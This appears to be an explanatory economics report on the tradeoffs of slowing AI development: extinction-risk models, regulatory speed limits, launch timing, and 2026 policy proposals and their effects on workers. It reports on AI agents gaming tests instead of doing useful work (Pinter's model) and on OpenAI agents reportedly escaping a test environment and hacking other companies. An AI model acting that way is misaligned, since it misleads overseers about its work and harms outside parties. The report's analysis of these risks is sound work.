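Jones also considers a one-time risk, which people take when they start to use AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for different benefits.

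| Utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited income | Unlimited income, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Bounded (7 − 1/c) | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Bounded, extra income loses value faster | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited income would raise utility from 6 to 7 under the formula 7 − 1/c, which would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction. But ordinary growth would eventually bring half of that gain anyway, so the justified risk falls to 7.1 percent. Halving the death rate, with no extra growth, would justify a risk of about 26 percent. Extinction and cures both change how long people live, so Jones describes them as "in the same units". A rich person has little use for another dollar but can enjoy another year about as much as the last one.

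Halving the death rate is an optimistic assumption, since it doubles life expectancy in this model from 100 to 200 years. If AI prevented a fifth of deaths, as in the middle case for cures, the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth would be about 15 percent. It would be lower still if safer, specialised tools could find many of the same cures.

Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings unlimited income but no cures, the acceptable risk under the formula 7 − 1/c falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because later generations would live longer too. Many people would reject that conclusion. Jones notes that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population,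 while many people think the chance of extinction is worse.

Jones's calculations compare using AI now with never using it. He accepts that waiting may be better if safety work can lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds a pause option to the model, corrects an error in the code, and finds that pausing is best under some assumptions.

### Waiting to learn about irreversible harm

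Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody does any safety work, because people may learn how dangerous a technology is before they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman study a technology that every sector of the economy could adopt and that may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their example, the chance of this is 20 percent. If it happens, the disaster strikes after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology can't go back to the old one.

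At first, the chance of a disaster in any given year is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1 percent. If being stuck with the technology would cost a sector $2 billion, the sector should adopt it only once it adds more than 0.01 × 0.5 × $2 billion = $10 million a year. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology has disastrous uses falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If the possible damage is still $2 billion, a gain of about $4 million a year is enough to justify adoption.

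The safest sectors should therefore adopt first and the most dangerous last. In the example, adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, but almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because more capable technology does more damage. With a discount rate of 4 percent, damage that starts at $10 million a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about $700 million at 2.6 percent growth and $5 billion at 3.8 percent.

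That result depends on several assumptions:

- The damage must be larger than what the technology produces. If it is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption.
- Growth must stay below the discount rate, so the 40 to 60 years can't be applied to AI that makes the economy grow 5 or 15 percent a year.
- People must learn about the danger simply by waiting.

If people learn about the technology mainly by using it, they learn little by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify trying it in a few sectors first. Caution can also discourage invention. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of makers' legal liability.

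In this model, unregulated firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. The remedy is to slow adoption in dangerous sectors, through taxes or temporary bans, while development continues. That would help if the danger comes from widespread use, but not if an AI system could escape control in the laboratory that builds it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator usually knows less about a new AI system than the company that makes it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for the best rule for a regulator who can't tell what the company has learned or how little it cares about harm to others. In their model, people learn both by waiting and by scaling up the technology, but no one can scale it back down.

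The best rule caps how far the company may scale by each date, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let a company run 1,000 AI agents this year and 5,000 next year if tests go well, but keep the limit at 1,000 if they go badly. At each date, the cap equals the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself.

If the company knows nothing more than the regulator, it scales up no further than the cap. If it stops at 400, it has either found a problem or decided to wait for more evidence. Since the company has more to gain from scaling than society does, any reason strong enough to stop it would also be a good enough reason for society to want it to stop. The outcome is therefore never worse on average than if the regulator had made every decision with its own information, and no other rule offers a stronger guarantee. A fixed tax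 doesn't offer this protection, because an overconfident company might pay it and scale up anyway.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a limited number of possible levels, this is the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a regulator who knew the company well might do better on average with another rule. The proof covers only a single company whose scale the regulator can measure and limit, and leaves out rivals abroad. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

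### Whether faster growth can make people safer

Slower progress isn't necessarily safer if dangerous technology already exists. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish state risk, which people face as long as they stay at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from advancing to the next level.

Suppose people can already engineer deadly viruses, the annual risk of extinction is 0.2 percent, and good defences are 50 years away. The total risk over those 50 years is about 10 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the defences arrive in 25 years and the total risk falls to about 5 percent. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety, as in Jones's model.

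Transition risk doesn't fall in this way. If reaching the next level takes 100 dangerous experiments, doing them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If doing twice as many a year makes each one twice as dangerous, because researchers have less time to check their work, the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is positive as long as there is any state risk, and may be high. In the 2024 version of their paper, they concede that acceleration can increase total risk if it adds enough danger directly or if governments fail badly enough at safety policy.

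This is a strong argument against stopping technological progress in general, but a weaker one against slowing the most advanced AI, because much of the danger people fear from it is transition risk and companies are racing one another. Researchers could keep working on vaccines and other defences during a slowdown, although they might have less help from AI.

### The best time for people alive today

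Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive in analyzing when to launch superintelligence. If it would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, launching it immediately gives them longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

Waiting is a third option. If safety work lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year, Bostrom's formula says to launch when the risk has fallen to

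(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after superintelligence, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The table shows Bostrom's results without discounting.

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
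| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless unless the risk is very high. If it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough.

Many of these waits are too short, because Bostrom's formulas overstate today's death rate. They set m₀ at 2.5 percent, but the actual rate is 0.76 percent. With the actual rate, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. It would be slightly shorter if the formulas included the rise in death rates as people now alive grow older. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the wait is 4.3 years instead of 2.6.

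Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AI companies have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then test the system itself. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before launch usually lasts from a few months to a few years, and developing AI faster to reach that stage sooner is often worthwhile. He also finds that if tests can reveal danger, it is better to choose the launch date based on their results than to fix it in advance.

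Commenters on Bostrom's LessWrong post object that counting only the years people alive today would live ignores their concern for whether humanity continues. Others point to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and to ordinary medical research as another way to extend life. Bostrom replies that he wanted to examine one moral view separately and doesn't think it is the whole truth. He agrees that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer for superintelligence.

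### Whether markets keep AI agents in line

Markets might limit some of the danger, because an AI agent that misbehaves costs its owner money. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing power from useful work, for instance to passing tests without solving the problem. In the model, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents divert more computing power.

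If software companies' AI agents spend more time gaming tests, human engineers have less useful AI work to build on. The companies then want fewer engineers, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents pursue profit as well as high test scores, this gives them more reason to return to useful work. The risk of a disaster counteracts this incentive by lowering the expected profit from useful work without reducing the value of test scores to the agents. The economy can therefore settle into either a good state with little gaming of tests or a bad one with a lot.

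In the one-sector version, firms can invest too much in AI because each ignores the risk it adds for everyone else, and a small joint cut would then make people better off. With two sectors, a general cut in AI investment could instead do harm. More AI in device making can make software scarcer and more expensive, which draws software agents back to useful work and lowers diversion overall.

Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic parameter values for the one-sector model, and their central answers put the economy in the good state. This is weak evidence because no one has measured how strongly real agents prefer test scores to useful work.

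### Where job losses would enter these models

Most of these models leave out economic disruption. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest, listing mass unemployment among the damage a technology might do, but they don't model workers or how people find new jobs. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that slower scaling also allows time to put economic policies in place. For example, a cap could stay low until a government has set up income support.

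In Jones's model everyone has the same income, so nobody loses a job. With the formula 7 − 1/c, a lasting 32.4 percent rise in consumption, equal to the rise in GDP in the extreme scenario, would justify a 3.9 percent risk of extinction. But total pay rises by only 0.5 percent in that scenario, which would justify a risk of less than 0.1 percent. Builders and cooks, whose pay rises by a third, might accept a 4 percent risk, while office workers, whose pay falls, should accept no risk for the sake of income. Cures could still make some risk worthwhile for both groups.

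Unequal gains also weaken the argument that growth makes people willing to pay more for safety. If the owners of capital receive most of the new income, most voters will be no more willing than before to give up consumption for safety.

In Bostrom's model, disruption would lower the quality of life after AI arrives. That hardly matters if AI adds 1,400 years to people's lives. But if it adds only 20 years and makes life 20 percent worse, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe drops from 33 to 17 percent. He also notes that laws against layoffs would probably slow AI progress slightly, so a government should count that effect when considering such laws.

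In Pinter's model, wages fall until everyone has work. If wages fell slowly, firms would lay people off. Useful AI work would then rise less in value, because fewer people would be working alongside the AI, and agents would have less reason to return to that work. Unemployment, a harm in itself, could therefore also make misaligned AI harder to restrain.

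## Proposals to slow AI and what they would do for workers

Most of the main proposals to slow AI in 2026 came from people worried about losing control of it, not about jobs. They would still affect workers, because delaying more capable AI also delays the job losses it would cause. The table shows what each proposal would slow, for how long, and how its sponsors want to use the time. The estimates in days and months are medians from Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

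| Proposal | What it would slow | By how much | Purpose of the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | Nothing yet | No delay | To build tools for slowing development later |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model (November) | Development | 2 to 3 days | To improve security and alignment |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 day waiting period (November) | Development | 3.5 to 5 months | To keep people in control of AI research |
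| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Development | Until a new agency has rules, and permanently for superintelligence | To write safety rules |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Development and adoption | Until Congress passes a broad AI law | To write laws on safety, jobs and energy |
| Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (June) | Displacement | Not specified | To support and retrain workers |

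Policies that slow displacement, unlike those that slow adoption, let firms use as much AI as they like but give them a reason to keep more of their workers.

### Slower development for the sake of safety

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI supported the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but expects a slowdown to become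 necessary only "at some point in the future".

The letter does not protect jobs by itself, but a government that can check which models companies are training could also slow development for economic reasons.

By November Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on how fast companies develop AI and use it to improve itself. One limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the arrival of AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain and assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

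Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland's model gives a delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which might slow it further.

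If these delays postponed a clerk's layoff by the same amount, three more days of work at a $50,000 salary would earn her about $410. Another 3.5 to 5 months would earn her $14,600 to $20,800. She would gain nothing if her employer could replace her with an existing model.

The waiting period would also spread job losses over a slightly longer period. It would delay automated AI research by two months and automated office work by 3.5 to 5 months, so the gap between them would grow by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. In the earlier example of 10 million displaced workers, extending a four-year displacement period by that much would cut their combined wait for new jobs by 2 to 4 percent.

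Such short delays would also cost little. If AI's abilities arrived 3.5 to 5 months late in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the average American would lose roughly $500 to $750 of income in 2030. A delay of two to three days would cost them $10 to $15.

Several extra months could help workers more if a government used them to prepare, but Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act. The time would be most useful if legislators had already written the laws and only needed to pass them or put them into effect.

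Amodei also wants to speed up medicine while AI development slows. He says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and comparison groups built from existing data in place of some trial patients. If such reforms saved a year, patients would get new drugs sooner even after a five-month delay in AI. But a government could make the same reforms without slowing AI, and patients would get the drugs even sooner.

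### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Companies that break the law could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders says companies are losing control of their technology. Greg Casar warns of the danger to Americans' security, freedom and lives, but neither sponsor mentions jobs.

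Even so, the bill could do more for wages than any other proposal in the table. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse permanently once machines can do every task. A ban that worked worldwide would prevent that, although employers could still replace people with the AI they already have. It would also prevent any cures and income that only more capable AI could bring.

The ban's effect on existing AI depends on how it defines superintelligence. According to the bill's summary, the definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator might decide that some current models qualify. Since the ban covers deployment as well as development, firms would then have to stop using those models, and the law would slow adoption too.

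The temporary pause would cost less than a permanent ban, but its length is open-ended. If the pause delayed AI's abilities by a year in the substantial scenario, the loss in 2030 would be about $1,800 per American. The bill doesn't set aside any of that time to help displaced workers. In June, Sanders introduced a separate bill for a public investment fund financed by a one-time tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The fund could give people without savings a share of AI's profits. But a ban on superintelligence would probably make the AI companies worth less, so the tax would raise less money.

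Both sponsors also have political reasons to act. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Fortune expects AI to be increasingly prominent in the 2028 presidential campaign. The magazine considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they could pass some kind of AI law. President Trump could still veto it.

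### Proposals aimed at jobs

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, links a halt more directly to jobs. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the halt, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Converge Digest lists protecting workers from displacement among the conditions, along with safety and limits on electricity price increases and on harm to local communities and the environment.

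A shortage of computing power would slow both the training of new models and the use of existing ones. In Restrepo's model, total wages still rise when computing power is scarce, but in Korinek and colleagues' model, average wages can fall if firms automate just as much. The halt would also put data-centre builders out of work immediately, while the bill leaves protections for everyone else to a later law. Hospitals and drug researchers need computing power too, so a general halt could delay cures as well as layoffs.

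Unions have bargained over automation. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and its contract bars film and television studios from requiring writers to use it. US dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 demanded limits on automation at ports. Contracts like these slow adoption in one industry without delaying drug research. However, they do more to protect union members who already have jobs than young people looking for work, and most US office workers have no union.

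At around 5 percent unemployment, Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework would start with tax credits over several years for firms that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into substantially different roles. For example, if a clerk costs an insurer $50,000 a year and software can do her work for $7,500, the insurer would need a credit of at least $42,500 to keep her in the same job. If she could do $40,000 worth of work in another role, a little over $10,000 would be enough, and the insurer could still use the software.

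Anthropic warns that such credits can keep unproductive firms alive and invite fraud. Some of the money would go to firms that would have kept their workers anyway. Amodei thinks governments should accept these inefficiencies because AI's productivity gains would probably make up for them.

If unemployment reached around 10 percent, Anthropic would also support rules on firms to slow the pace of displacement. This threshold could be too high. Unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent in the substantial scenario, so the rules would never apply. In the extreme scenario it reaches 11.9 percent, but about three quarters of the increase would have happened by the time it passed 10 percent. Anthropic advises governments to watch other measures too, but the only numerical thresholds for its tiers are unemployment rates, which don't count people who have given up looking for work.

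The framework has clearer plans than most of the other proposals for using the time it would gain. One is to modernise unemployment insurance, because many states' old computer systems failed under so many claims during the pandemic. Another is to extend benefits automatically when unemployment rises, so workers don't have to wait for Congress. Amodei's company has promised $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

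Anthropic sells the technology that could displace these workers. A 10 percent threshold would let the company keep selling to employers without such limits for years, though the rules would reduce its sales if they took effect. The company also says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of the cost of supporting people.

### Whether fast growth is worth the disruption

The economist Michael Strain argues in an AEI op-ed that productivity growth of 5 or 6 percent a year would be worth the disruption. Output per worker doubles in 12 to 14 years at that rate, compared with 47 years at the 1.5 percent typical after the 2008 financial crisis. Strain accepts that many people in the declining industrial towns of the American Midwest would have preferred slower productivity growth in recent decades, but he argues that everyone alive today is better off because earlier generations didn't slow the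 spread of electricity and mass production.

This is a serious argument because slowing down also has lasting costs. If Americans had given up one percentage point of annual growth for the past 50 years to protect existing jobs, incomes would now be almost 40 percent lower, including those of most displaced workers' children.

Strain's conclusion looks reasonable for something like the substantial scenario, in which GDP grows 5.4 percent in a year, average pay rises and unemployment stays low. It is much harder to defend in the extreme scenario, where growth is almost three times as fast but workers' total pay barely rises. He also relies on the safety net to handle the disruption, but the US government has compensated displaced workers poorly in the past. Someone who shares his optimism about growth could therefore still want slower adoption until workers have better support.

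### Regulatory capture

David Sacks objects that the companies asking for rules would benefit from them. He calls this "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits.

Rules can protect large companies from competition because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on them, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue spends all of it. With fewer competitors, AI companies could charge more. Workers might then lose their jobs somewhat later, but more of the gains from automation would go to the owners of a few companies.

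Critics who want strict regulation also distrust Anthropic's motives. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that the company was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. That is about the size of US GDP, and Anthropic could hardly earn it without taking over a great deal of work that people now do. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement, according to Reuters, so investors don't seem to have expected the plan to hurt the company.

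Some details of Amodei's November plan count against Sacks's charge. A company that wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei instead says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should remain liable even if they follow the rules. Congress could also exempt small companies from the most expensive requirements.

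Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks also argues companies can slow down without the government's permission. Anthropic has done so, but its own waiting period is 14 days, shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants for everyone. Suppose two companies share a $20 billion market equally. If both slow down, each still earns $10 billion. If only one does, it might earn $5 billion and its rival $15 billion. Each therefore has a reason to keep going whatever the other does, even if both would rather slow down together. Axios compares the companies' situation to this kind of problem, called a prisoner's dilemma.

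*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another in September. Without a binding rule, however, each company still gains by slowing less than it promised.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it can't ensure safety by itself. Liability would do even less for displaced workers. A hospital could sue over software that harmed a patient, but a clerk normally can't sue an AI company for making software that does her job well.

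### Countries that do not slow down

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears it would give China an advantage. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China didn't slow down, a waiting period that delayed US companies by 3.5 to 5 months would reduce a lead of that size to between 1 and 8.5 months, and a pause of a year or more would eliminate it.

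The United States could then lose profits and tax revenue from AI companies without saving many jobs, because American employers could buy Chinese models. Workers would be worse off than without a slowdown, since the government would have less money to support them. The government could ban foreign models, but that would be a limit on adoption, which it could impose without slowing American AI companies.

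Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, particularly by controlling chip exports. He still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead, so he wants an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

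Sanders's bills also seek similar rules in other countries. The superintelligence ban calls for international agreements, and the data-centre bill would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections. Such restrictions work only while those countries can't make good enough equipment themselves or buy it elsewhere.

The objection is weaker against proposals to slow adoption. China gains little if American insurers take five years to automate claims instead of two. American AI companies would sell less, though, and have less to spend on research. Exporters would also have higher costs than foreign competitors that automated sooner. This is another reason for a country acting alone to limit adoption mainly in local services.

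### What the public wants

In a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that concern about the pace crosses party lines.

About eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most rated economic growth as highly important, about half said so of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competition with China. Trump's main objection to slowing AI, competition with China, therefore seems to matter less to the public than jobs do.

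These answers don't show what people would give up to slow AI. Respondents could call both growth and job protection very important without choosing between them. People can also mean different things by "developing too fast." One truck driver told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. Limits on their use would protect him more directly than a pause in training new AI models. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept $1,800 less income in 2030, or wait six months longer for a new cancer drug, to give office workers another year to prepare.
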